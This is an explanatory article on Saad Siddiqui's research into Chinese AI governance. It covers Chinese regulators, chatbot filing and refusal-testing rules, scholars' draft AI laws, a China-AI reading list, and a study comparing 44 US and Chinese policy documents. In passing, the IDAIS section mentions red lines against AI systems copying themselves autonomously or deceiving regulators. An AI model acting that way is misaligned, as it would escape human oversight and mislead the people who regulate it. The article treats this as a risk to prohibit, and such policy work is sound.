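# Saad Siddiqui's writing on AI governance and AI safety in China

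## Siddiqui's work and the Chinese institutions it describes

Saad Siddiqui is an AI policy researcher at the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme risks from AI, and an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Siddiqui studied politics and anthropology at Cambridge, then took a master's in global affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar and completed an intensive Mandarin course. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Saad Siddiqui* also lists work as a management consultant at Bain and Company in Singapore, with clients in consumer goods and advanced chip manufacturing, and a Winter Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Siddiqui worked on cooperation between China and the West on AI safety. The SAIF post appears to be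 current. *Global Perspectives* (2026), an interview published in March by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, gives SAIF as Siddiqui's employer, and the profile *Saad Siddiqui* from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, gives the job title as Senior AI Policy Researcher.

Most of Siddiqui's writing explains to people outside China what Chinese AI documents contain, or works out what China and its rivals could usefully discuss. The main pieces, in order of date:

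- February 2024, joint: an annotated reading list on China and AI, compiled with Gabriel Wagner, Sarah Godek and Sarah Weiler and updated in June 2025.
- 2024, sole author: *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog*, a comparison of two versions of a draft AI law by Chinese scholars.
- 2024, joint with Shao Heng: *Key Chinese GenAI Security Standard Changelog*, on successive versions of a standard for generative AI.
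- April 2025, joint, with Ben Bucknall as first author: *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).
- June 2025, joint: a study of 44 US and Chinese documents by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which also exists as a longer Oxford Martin report.

*Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces a fortnightly newsletter from the Safe AI Forum (SAIF). The newsletter should not count as Siddiqui's own writing because the organisation publishes it.

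### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

At SAIF, Siddiqui supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial (Track II) talks between senior AI scientists from China and the West, held without government negotiators. The scientists usually end a meeting by signing a joint statement. The AI safety research group FAR.AI developed the inaugural Oxford dialogue in 2023 with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later co-founded SAIF, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. SAIF then operated under FAR.AI's financial sponsorship until it became an independent non-profit, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced.

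The 2023 statement was a call for coordinated global action on AI risks. A later statement, from Beijing, set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators. A meeting in Venice followed in 2024. In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai alongside the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering, and signed a statement in which they called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design. The *Special Edition* of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, covered that meeting.

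It is hard to say how much any of this influences governments. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, credited the statements with informing policy in many countries, including China. But his remark appears in FAR.AI's own announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, and he did not name any rule there that the statements had changed. The recommendations in the 44-document study also include further work for IDAIS, which Siddiqui's own employer organises.

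### Four bodies

Four Chinese institutions recur in Siddiqui's work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services offered to the public. It grew out of the control of online content and also has a party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC drafts binding rules, often with other ministries, and runs the system in which companies register their algorithms and models. Its provincial offices handle much of the paperwork.

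The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms, manufacturing and the growth of the AI industry. It co-signed the 2023 rules on generative AI and has its own AI standards programme. The programme's standards committee, set up in December 2024, includes a working group on safety.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that also tests AI models. Its reports and benchmark results are among the more informative Chinese sources on model safety, though a good score does not authorize a company to launch anything. According to ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, CAICT reported in 2025 that all fifteen models in its hallucination test made things up at a rate above 10 percent. CAICT has since launched a 2026 round of safety evaluations, which ChinAI also covered.

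TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and it writes the AI safety standards that matter most to companies with public chatbots. Its membership shows how much these institutions overlap, which statements about what "China wants" or "China has decided" tend to obscure. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the AI safety group that TC260 set up in 2026, and that the vice-chairs include Wei Kai from CAICT and Sheng Xiaobao from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Wei, who comes from MIIT's think tank, therefore helps lead work on standards that the CAC may later rely on.

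### How much force a document has

Political weight and legal force are different things in China, and confusing them is probably the easiest way to misjudge a Chinese AI document.

Decisions of the Communist Party carry the most political weight. In 2024 the party's Central Committee resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the translation that Siddiqui and colleagues use. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held its first session dedicated to AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the July 2026 World AI Conference, the subject of expert comments collected in *Forum* by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Officials take such signals very seriously, and new regulation often follows, but Politburo readouts do not specify what a company must file when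 it launches a product.

National laws, which the legislature passes, rank above ministry rules. China has no general AI law. The legislature put AI legislation into its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The amended Cybersecurity Law, however, now has an article on AI directing the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. AI Safety in China judged that the article created no new legal requirements.

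That leaves most of the concrete duties to regulations from the CAC and other ministries. Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, picked out three as having the most effect: the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media such as deepfakes), and the rules on generative AI, then still in draft. All three are binding and require companies to file information with the government.

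Standards explain how to comply with the rules, but China's GB/T national standards are only recommended, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from one. Technical documents have even less formal standing. In practice, though, companies may treat them much like binding rules. When TC260 published TC260-003, a technical document on generative AI, in February 2024, companies followed it because no other official text explained in detail how to carry out the security assessment that the binding rules required. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* includes it among the provisional texts that companies widely obey because regulators favour them.

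Expert drafts have no legal force, even when they look like legislation. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, wrote a "model law" on AI with chapters and articles, which an editor's note in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) calls an "unofficial scholars' draft". Such a text is evidence of what some well-placed lawyers want, and perhaps of what legislators will read. Several Chinese developers have also signed safety commitments, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes, but these are voluntary and depend on each company's willingness to keep them.

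### Launching a chatbot

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other regulators issued on 10 July 2023, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023). Article 17 applies to any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which covers more or less every public chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing with the CAC.

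Algorithm filing began before the chatbot boom, with the rules on recommendation algorithms. The CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022). Under those rules, a company files within ten working days of starting its service, so the government could learn about an algorithm after the public had started using it. The 2023 measures refer to the same procedure. Someone who read only the legal text would conclude that a chatbot can go online before it is registered.

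The process turned out to be stricter in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most detailed account. Bit Wise read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, spoke with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers described two parallel procedures. The original algorithm filing still exists and is largely a formality. For public-facing generative AI, the authorities then ask for a second, much harder filing of the model itself. The company hands over its documents and creates test accounts so the provincial cyberspace office can test the model before launch. If the answers do not satisfy the CAC, the company retrains and resubmits the model, sometimes several times.

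Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has cited lawyers who observed that many firms only register their assessments and need no licence. Matt Sheehan holds that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews fit Sheehan's description better, at least for public chatbots in 2024, because a regulator that can keep a product offline until it complies has the main power of a licensing authority. The evidence is thin in places, though. The lawyers contradicted one another on who starts the process and whether provincial offices run tests themselves, and they agreed that procedures kept changing.

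The company turns to GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that succeeded TC260-003, for guidance on passing. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards administration issued it on 25 April 2025 as *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, the model and safety measures around the service, and its introduction links it directly to filing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English version as *Cybersecurity Technology*. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

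The file, as Bit Wise described it in 2024, includes a security self-assessment, the user service agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. A second Bit Wise article, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, explains the May 2024 draft of the standard, which asked for a bank of 2,000 questions and required the model to refuse more than 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. NetEase, a technology company, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, since provincial offices often wanted more than the written minimum. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend caution, but its advice fits what the lawyers said about repeated rounds of testing.

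If a company's app calls a model that has already completed the filing, for example through a programming interface, the company only needs to register the app with the local cyberspace office. Apps already online must also show users which filed model they run on and its number. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. In August 2024, there were 190 filed models. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the CAC publishes only successes and a model that falls short can stay in the queue.

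### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of GB/T 45654-2025 contains the word *anquan* (安全) twice. CSET translates it once as "security", inside "cybersecurity", and once as "safety", in "Basic Safety Requirements". The standard's own English title has "Basic security requirements". Neither translation is wrong, because *anquan* covers both protection against accidents and unintended harm, which English-speaking AI researchers call safety, and protection against attack or deliberate misuse, which they call security. CSET's translators say they preferred "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

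Siddiqui's joint work also uses both "security" and "safety". The changelog written with Shao Heng has "Security Standard" in its title, while the 44-document study calls TC260-003 "an AI safety standard". A reader who searches in English for only one of these words will miss part of the discussion, or mistake two versions of one text for separate projects.

The larger danger is assuming that a Chinese text addresses the same concerns as the English-language debate. The May 2024 draft listed 31 *anquan* risks, and the group it treated most strictly included content that undermines national unity and social stability, which in practice means political speech that China censors. A reader who sees the term "AI safety standard" may instead expect rules against models that deceive their makers or help to build weapons. The Central Committee's 2024 call for oversight of AI "safety" also uses *anquan*,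 and it is unclear from the phrase alone whether the party meant runaway models, censorship, or both.

*Anquan* does not always mean censorship either. In September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology, both familiar to Western safety researchers. The most reliable guide to what the word means in a given document is the risks the document lists and the tests it requires.

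## Guides to Chinese sources and draft laws

Siddiqui has worked on guides for people who follow China's AI policy but do not read Chinese, a group that includes most of those who follow it from outside China. These readers cannot check for themselves which risks a standard lists, so they depend on translations and newsletters, and on somebody's judgement about which of those to trust.

### The China x AI Reference List

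Gabriel Wagner, Siddiqui, Sarah Godek and Sarah Weiler first published the China x AI Reference List in February 2024. It grew out of the readings for a six-week discussion group that the China & Global Priorities Group ran in 2023. The compilers describe themselves as non-Chinese volunteers with backgrounds in China studies. They date the updated edition to June 2025, but it includes a Chinese government action plan from July, so they evidently kept adding to it.

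The list begins with domestic governance, from how the Communist Party works to AI regulations, standards, model testing and ethics. It then covers international questions, such as the supposed AI race with the United States and the dialogues between the two countries. The next parts cover the views of Chinese scientists, companies, the military and the public, and then the inputs to AI: algorithms, computing power, data, capital and talent. An appendix covers US export controls on chips. Within each part, the more basic readings generally come first. The coverage is uneven, and the compilers admit that they surveyed algorithms, capital and talent only cursorily.

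The annotations are the most useful part, because the compilers are willing to criticise what they recommend. For example, they include *China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 report from CSET, because few other broad overviews exist, but they dispute parts of it. They say it implies that China wants artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. They read the policies it quotes as more commercial, aimed at a larger market share for Chinese firms in new industries. They also object that the report treats many separate bodies as if they acted together and misdescribes research at some large Chinese labs. However, the notes are short, and a reader who doesn't know Chinese has to take some of these corrections on trust.

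Their note on a dispute about Baidu is more even-handed. The *South China Morning Post* claimed that Chinese researchers had connected language models from Baidu and iFlytek to military applications, and Baidu's shares fell sharply. The compilers include a rebuttal from the newsletter Pekingnology and note that the newsletter's publisher has close ties to the party-state and a reason to defend the company. But they think the rebuttal has some merit, because the researchers seem to have asked the models for advice on military situations, which is very different from building them into weapons.

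#### Whether regulation slows Chinese developers

Some writers argue that the rules hold Chinese companies back, and others that the rules help them. The compilers call this a "key, unresolved debate" and give readings for each side.

ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* cites Siddiqui's changelog with Shao Heng as a record of demands that softened between drafts of the generative AI security standard. The first version of the standard, for instance, called for a blacklist of training data sources. The binding rules on generative AI also softened. The April 2023 draft required developers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text required only "effective measures" to improve the data.

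The final rules were easier on developers than the first drafts, but they may still be a heavy burden. A company that has to retrain and resubmit a chatbot several times before launch, as some did in 2024, loses time to a competitor abroad that doesn't. Measuring the burden would require data on how long approval takes and how many products companies abandon, and the CAC publishes neither.

The compilers leave other disputes open too. They include writers who think Chinese AI is starting to pull ahead, and an older article arguing that the gap with Western models was larger than many observers believed. They note that experts disagree about how long export controls should take to affect Chinese chipmaking, partly because Chinese companies hold stocks of chips they can no longer buy. They also separate studies of the "AI race" from influential essays that assume there is one.

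#### Safety funding

The compilers knew of no systematic analysis of how much China spends on AI safety, and gave a few examples only as illustrations. In 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a main government funder of basic research, proposed six projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each. Two of the six research directions open to applicants dealt directly with safety, one on aligning large models with human values and the other on automatically evaluating generative models. The six projects together came to about $420,000, and the share that went to safety may have been much smaller. The compilers had no figures for AI labs but suspected that the labs spent more.

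This part of the list also covers China's 16 technology "mega-projects", which run up to 2030. One of them is on AI, and estimates put each at around 50 billion yuan. That figure should not be counted as safety funding, because the compilers identify only one sub-project as relevant. Renmin University leads it, it concerns the legal system for "trustworthy AI", and the compilers give no budget for it. AI Safety in China returned to safety funding in October 2026.

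#### The compilers' cautions

The compilers tell readers to be wary of any source that claims "China does X", because China is not a monolith and even the party-state is made up of bodies and people with their own plans. They call machine translation useful but imperfect. For example, *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and a translation program has to pick one without showing the reader the other. They also advise people without Chinese language skills or experience of living in China not to form very strong views from the few sources on the list.

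The list's compilers rely heavily on Concordia AI, citing its reports on standards, ethics, expert opinion, company practice and public attitudes. Someone who works through the list in order will therefore get much of their picture of AI safety in China from one organisation. Wagner now co-writes Concordia's newsletter.

### The model law and Siddiqui's changelog

In 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced it would work towards an AI law. That August a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published version 1.0 of its model law.

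The first version already contained the two ideas that have attracted the most attention abroad: a "negative list" of AI activities that would require a government permit, with a lighter registration system for others, and a National AI Office. Contributors to a DigiChina forum discussed both in August 2023, along with the draft's articles on human control of AI and on a duty for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on) to report on their social responsibility. The office was supposed to prevent fragmented regulation, but it would probably also have taken some authority from the CAC, MIIT and other ministries that already share responsibility for regulating AI.

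Siddiqui compared successive versions of this text for ChinAI. Ding (2024) published the comparison as *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog* on 22 April, six days after version 2.0 came out. Ding labelled it "v1.0-to-1.1-to-2.0", so it also covers a minor revision that the CASS team issued on 7 September 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, summarises that revision. In the reading list, the DigiChina forum covers version 1.0, Siddiqui's piece covers the changes up to version 2.0, and Concordia's analysis covers version 3.0.

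This account of the main additions in version 2.0 draws on the press and the drafters, not on Siddiqui's findings. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), the new text proposed open-source AI communities, with guidelines for companies. The text also added provisions on training data and personal information during research and development, protection for AI-generated output, and how to identify infringement. The drafters' summary, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), shows that they kept the negative list with its licensing and registration.

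The Global Times headline is a small example of the problem the compilers warn about. A group of academics presented a proposal at a conference, and the state-run newspaper described it as the nation's, although China had not issued it as a law. Comparing the versions is of limited use for the same reason. A new article on open source shows that Zhou's team changed its mind or took advice, but it is weak evidence of what ministries or legislators think.

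### The rival draft

A second group of scholars released a proposed AI law in Beijing on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the model law. The drafters included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The English text is Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

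This draft gives a good deal of attention to liability, setting out situations in which developers, providers or users of AI are responsible for its misuse. According to CSET's introduction to its translation, the draft would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases and would protect some content that people create with AI's help. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told Global Times that the proposal also covers the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, and uses policy incentives to encourage insurance against AI risks.

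Both drafts single out some AI for closer control. Zhou's team starts from a list of activities that need a permit. Zhang's group has a category of "critical AI" that receives special attention in its supervision rules, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

The clearest institutional difference between the two drafts is the National AI Office, a central feature of the CASS proposal. Neither CSET's introduction nor AGORA's summary mentions a comparable new body in the rival draft, but a short summary may leave things out. An article in that draft assigning the work to existing ministries would be stronger evidence. The reading list includes two pages of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) for a direct comparison.

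### Version 3.0 and the wait for a law

Zhou's team published version 3.0 on 29 March 2025. It kept the licensing system for high-risk uses. AI Safety in China picked out these changes:

- **Article 11** adds ethics to the law's general principles, and **Article 49** requires public bodies that research, provide or use AI to set up ethics reviews.
- **Article 21** lets developers train open-source models on online data, even when it is under copyright, unless the creators opt out. **Article 81** shields companies from copyright liability under certain conditions.
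- **Article 24** obliges the government to review its AI rules and to change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety.
- **Article 62** asks for more transparency and security from AI that runs directly on a user's device.
- **Article 70** protects people who report serious harms, security risks or violations such as falsified security assessments. Companies would need internal reporting systems, the central government would open its own channels, and institutions that retaliated would face penalties.

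The whistleblower article matters most for AI safety because China's filing system depends heavily on what companies report about their own models, and an employee may be the only person who can show that a security assessment is false. Concordia compared the article with proposals in California but found that, overall, version 3.0 did little to refine the earlier safety suggestions. On copyright, Zhou's team moved closer to Zhang's group, although the new permission covers only open-source models.

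Neither proposal has become law, and the sources seem to contradict each other on whether the legislature still plans one. The reading list said in 2025 that the legislature's latest plan contained no intention to draft an AI law that year, while Legal 500 counts AI legislation in the plans for both 2025 and 2026. The plans may mention legislation about AI without promising a single general law, which could explain the difference. Legal 500 infers from them that dedicated legislation is still under consideration.

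So far the legislature has dealt with AI piecemeal. In August 2026 its Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. On 6 November it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by contrast, is presented by its drafters as a move away from "sectoral or reactive regulation" towards a comprehensive system.

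A general law is still possible. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (July 2026) opens by stating that China intends to speed up AI legislation, and includes an interview with two legal scholars, one from CASS. Until an official draft appears, outsiders must rely on scholars' texts for clues. AI Safety in China was still covering "expert draft AI Laws" in October 2026.

### The China AI Bulletin

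Reading lists go out of date quickly. After the 2025 update, one reader said that a recommended report on chip smuggling was already "rather outdated", and the compilers replaced it. The Safe AI Forum tries to keep up with events through its China AI Bulletin.

Safe AI Forum draws on Chinese government filings, standards, lab releases and industry news, and opens each briefing with a summary that takes a minute or less to read. It covers five areas:

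- new models from leading Chinese labs
- technical AI safety research
- China's part in international AI governance
- domestic rules and standards
- export controls and economic policy

Much of this overlaps with Concordia's newsletter, which also covers safety research and regulation and reported on new Chinese export controls on AI in October 2026. The Bulletin is somewhat broader because it regularly covers model releases and industrial policy.

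SAIF justifies the newsletter by claiming that people discussing international coordination often have an "incomplete or outdated picture" of what is happening in China. This is plausible. For a time, English readers who wanted to know what the generative AI standard required had CSET's translation of an early draft, and the reading list's compilers had to warn them that the final text was different. But SAIF's welcome post gives no examples of a discussion that went wrong for this reason, and SAIF has an interest in making the claim because it encourages people to subscribe.

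The welcome post has no byline, and SAIF says the views in the Bulletin are those of individual authors, so an issue counts as Siddiqui's only if it carries Siddiqui's name.

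## The comparison of 44 US and Chinese documents

Siddiqui's guides help readers understand Chinese texts, mostly one at a time. The study of 44 documents compares US and Chinese texts to find where the two countries already think alike about AI. Siddiqui wrote it with seven co-authors, including Lujain Ibrahim, Kristy Loke and ChinAI's Jeffrey Ding. They published it in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

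The longer Oxford Martin version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), came out five months earlier and explains the purpose of the comparison. Siddiqui and his colleagues wanted to find the topics on which future talks had the best chance of progress, a more modest aim than measuring how far the two countries agree. They looked for common ground and set aside topics that were too sensitive or tied up with existing tensions.

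### How the study works

The authors collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They picked out passages, which they call quotes, and sorted them by topic using an adapted version of the AGORA database's taxonomy. The paper also refers to a few later developments, such as the Central Committee's July 2024 decision.

| Who issued the documents | Chinese documents | Chinese quotes | US documents | US quotes |
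|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 115 | 3 | 22 |
| Communist Party | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| State executive bodies | 11 | 57 | 9 | 161 |
| Legislature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 241 | 14 | 189 |

For each topic, the authors then compared the quotes from the two countries and rated the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap is strong if most or all of the material shows the same understanding of the topic, moderate if there is some shared understanding but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

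No numerical cut-off separates these grades. A difference in emphasis is enough for a weak grade, so "weak" can mean that the two countries disagree, or only that one writes about a topic much more than the other.

### The grades

| Degree of overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited user transparency; poor reliability | Using AI for safety; convening stakeholders |
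| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias and discrimination; poor robustness; models that are hard to interpret or explain | Adversarial testing; model evaluations; watermarking; external auditing; licensing and registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Seven of the eight risks have at least moderate overlap, but only seven of the twelve governance approaches do. This is not very surprising, since it is easier to agree that unreliable AI is a problem than on who should check it and what happens if it fails.

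**User transparency** means telling users about an AI system and its outputs. The main US source is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which treats transparency as a basis for accountability. In China, TC260-003 requires services to disclose certain information about their models. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to explain to users how they recommend content, which Siddiqui and colleagues consider a similar idea in a slightly different context.

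Reliability is probably the clearest match. NIST defines it as the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure". MIIT and CAICT use the term similarly and treat it as something to standardise. A Chinese standard on machine learning requires specific reliability tests.

**Convening stakeholders** means bringing different groups together to comment on AI or take part in developing it. The US evidence comes largely from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for councils of government agencies, public participation, and consultation with companies, academics and civil society. China's rules on deep synthesis encourage the industry to govern itself, and people from universities, companies and government write standards together. But the explicit Chinese calls for convening are in the two unofficial draft laws.

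The authors report that the rival to the CASS draft would work through existing institutions, a point the short English summaries leave open.

**Using AI for safety** covers a wider mix of things. Biden's order asked the defence and homeland security departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Tencent described using AI to predict cyberattacks. CAICT uses AI models to help evaluate other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, argued that widening access to language models protects against harm better than restricting it.

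#### Moderate overlap

A moderate grade can cover quite different situations. Both sides see a problem with interpretability (how far people can understand why a model behaves as it does), but the US documents express more optimism about solving it. Chinese companies tend to describe the problem as inherent in the technology, and SenseTime lists "interpretability risk" as a separate risk.

On cybersecurity, the two sides agree about preventing theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They have less in common on the security of the surrounding software, which gets more attention in the Chinese documents. Both governments call for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The US focuses largely on very capable general-purpose models, while the Chinese requirements apply to AI systems of all kinds.

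#### Why privacy is weak

Privacy is the only risk with a weak grade. This may be because of which documents the authors chose, rather than because one of the two governments doesn't care about privacy.

The paper does not explain this grade separately. The nearest evidence is a passage on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while revealing less about the individuals in it. Biden's order called them critical to protecting privacy. The authors found much less about them in the Chinese documents, although Alibaba recommended technical measures to reduce the collection of personal information.

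But the authors acknowledge that they left out China's main privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, which has been in force since November 2021. The US has no comparable federal law. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of AI documents, but it means the grade is weak evidence of China's privacy policy. At most, it shows that the AI documents in the sample treat privacy differently.

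The paper also doesn't explain the weak governance grades individually. The weak grade for risk assessments is hard to understand, because China requires security assessments for public chatbots and NIST's framework is a guide to managing risk. The authors may have had good reasons, such as differences in what the assessments cover, but a reader can't check them.

### Licensing and registration

The grade for licensing and registration is easier to follow because both countries had concrete rules when the authors collected their documents.

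Biden's order required a company to report to the federal government if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. The company also had to disclose who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. In China, a company must file if its service can sway public opinion or mobilise the public, regardless of the amount of computing power involved.

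A company that trains a small chatbot and offers it to the public in China must file it with the CAC. Biden's order would not have required the company to report anything, because the training would have used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

The US order would have required a company to report a model trained above that threshold even if only its own engineers could use it. China's filing duty would not apply to such a model because there is no public service.

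Both duties would cover a very large model behind a public chatbot. The US wanted to know about models that might threaten national security, while the CAC also wants to know what the chatbot will tell people, including about politics.

Siddiqui and colleagues grade this overlap as moderate, which fits their criteria. Both governments wanted companies to give them information about certain models, but they chose the models in very different ways. Someone else could reasonably have called the overlap weak, arguing that a rule's purpose matters more than the reporting it requires. The grade depends partly on how generally one describes the rules.

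#### What has changed since

President Trump rescinded Biden's order, including its compute threshold for reporting, on 20 January 2025, the same day the longer version of the study came out.

Trump's own order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or pre-release approval.

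Based on the order's text, the overlap between the US and China is now weak. China requires companies to file before launching a public chatbot, and the US has ruled out using this order to require anything similar.

US and Chinese practice may be more alike than the documents are, though. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This description recalls the dispute over whether China's algorithm filing amounts to licensing. The comparison is hard to judge because the administration finalised its testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner complained in October that it had not been released. A study that relies on public documents cannot include it.

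China's side has changed too. In October 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that two AI companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), this came days after the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but companies would face controls on transferring the technology itself. A Chinese company may therefore now have to register a model for reasons other than public opinion.

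### How far to trust the grades

The US side of the sample depends heavily on one administration. Executive-branch documents supply 161 of the 189 US quotes, or 85 percent, and most of these come from Biden's order. This was a reasonable choice in April 2024, when the order was the most important US government document on AI. The paper also lists the number of quotes from each type of issuer, so readers can see the imbalance. But because of this reliance on Biden's order, many of the grades compare China with a US policy that no longer exists.

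The Chinese side has a different imbalance, with companies supplying 115 of the 241 quotes, or 48 percent, compared with 12 percent on the US side. Party and state bodies supply only about a third. The study therefore often compares the White House or NIST with Alibaba or Tencent. On robustness, for example, it compares NIST's definition with a white paper from Alibaba and another from industry, and the authors admit it is unclear whether the Chinese sources use the same definition.

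The authors deliberately included company documents, which makes sense because companies build and test the models and would have to carry out much of what any talks agreed. The authors also name the company each time, so a reader interested only in governments can ignore those passages. Leaving them out matters in some places. Without Tencent and Zhipu, the paper's only Chinese evidence for using AI for safety is CAICT's use of models in its evaluations, which would be thin support for a strong grade.

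Readers also cannot tell how consistently the authors sorted and graded the quotes. In this kind of research, two people often code the same passages separately and report how often they agree, a measure known as inter-coder reliability. The authors report no such measure. Their published criteria help, but terms such as "key differences" leave a lot to judgement, as the licensing example shows. If each of the 430 quotes counted once, the 20 topics would average only about 12 Chinese and nine US quotes each, so a few decisions about where to put a passage could change a grade.

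I expect a second coder would agree with the strong grades more often than with the distinctions between moderate and weak, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

#### Shared words and shared meaning

The most serious objection is that two governments can use the same words but want different things. Reading the documents in the original languages helps, since Siddiqui and co-authors did not have to rely on a translator's choice between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. But they still had to sort Chinese passages into categories with English names, and a shared category can make two aims look more alike than they are.

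The strong grade for using AI for safety covers fixing software, predicting cyberattacks, evaluating models and giving more people access to them. Everyone involved agrees that AI can help with safety, but that agreement is very general. Tsinghua University researchers suggest yet another meaning in *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* ("What could a US–China AI dialogue discuss?"), where they see promise in talks on using AI against crime and terrorism, and on the problems that AI creates for governing society. A US official might welcome cooperation against terrorism in principle but worry about helping China monitor its own citizens.

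Convening has a similar problem. Biden's order explicitly included civil society, while the Chinese standards the paper cites show cooperation only among universities, companies and government.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out this difficulty in several places. They note that bias depends on context, and that Baichuan, a Chinese developer, acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. Both governments have said they want to work with other countries on AI, but the authors doubt whether such broad statements amount to real overlap. They also warn that the two countries may mention the same dangerous capability for different reasons.

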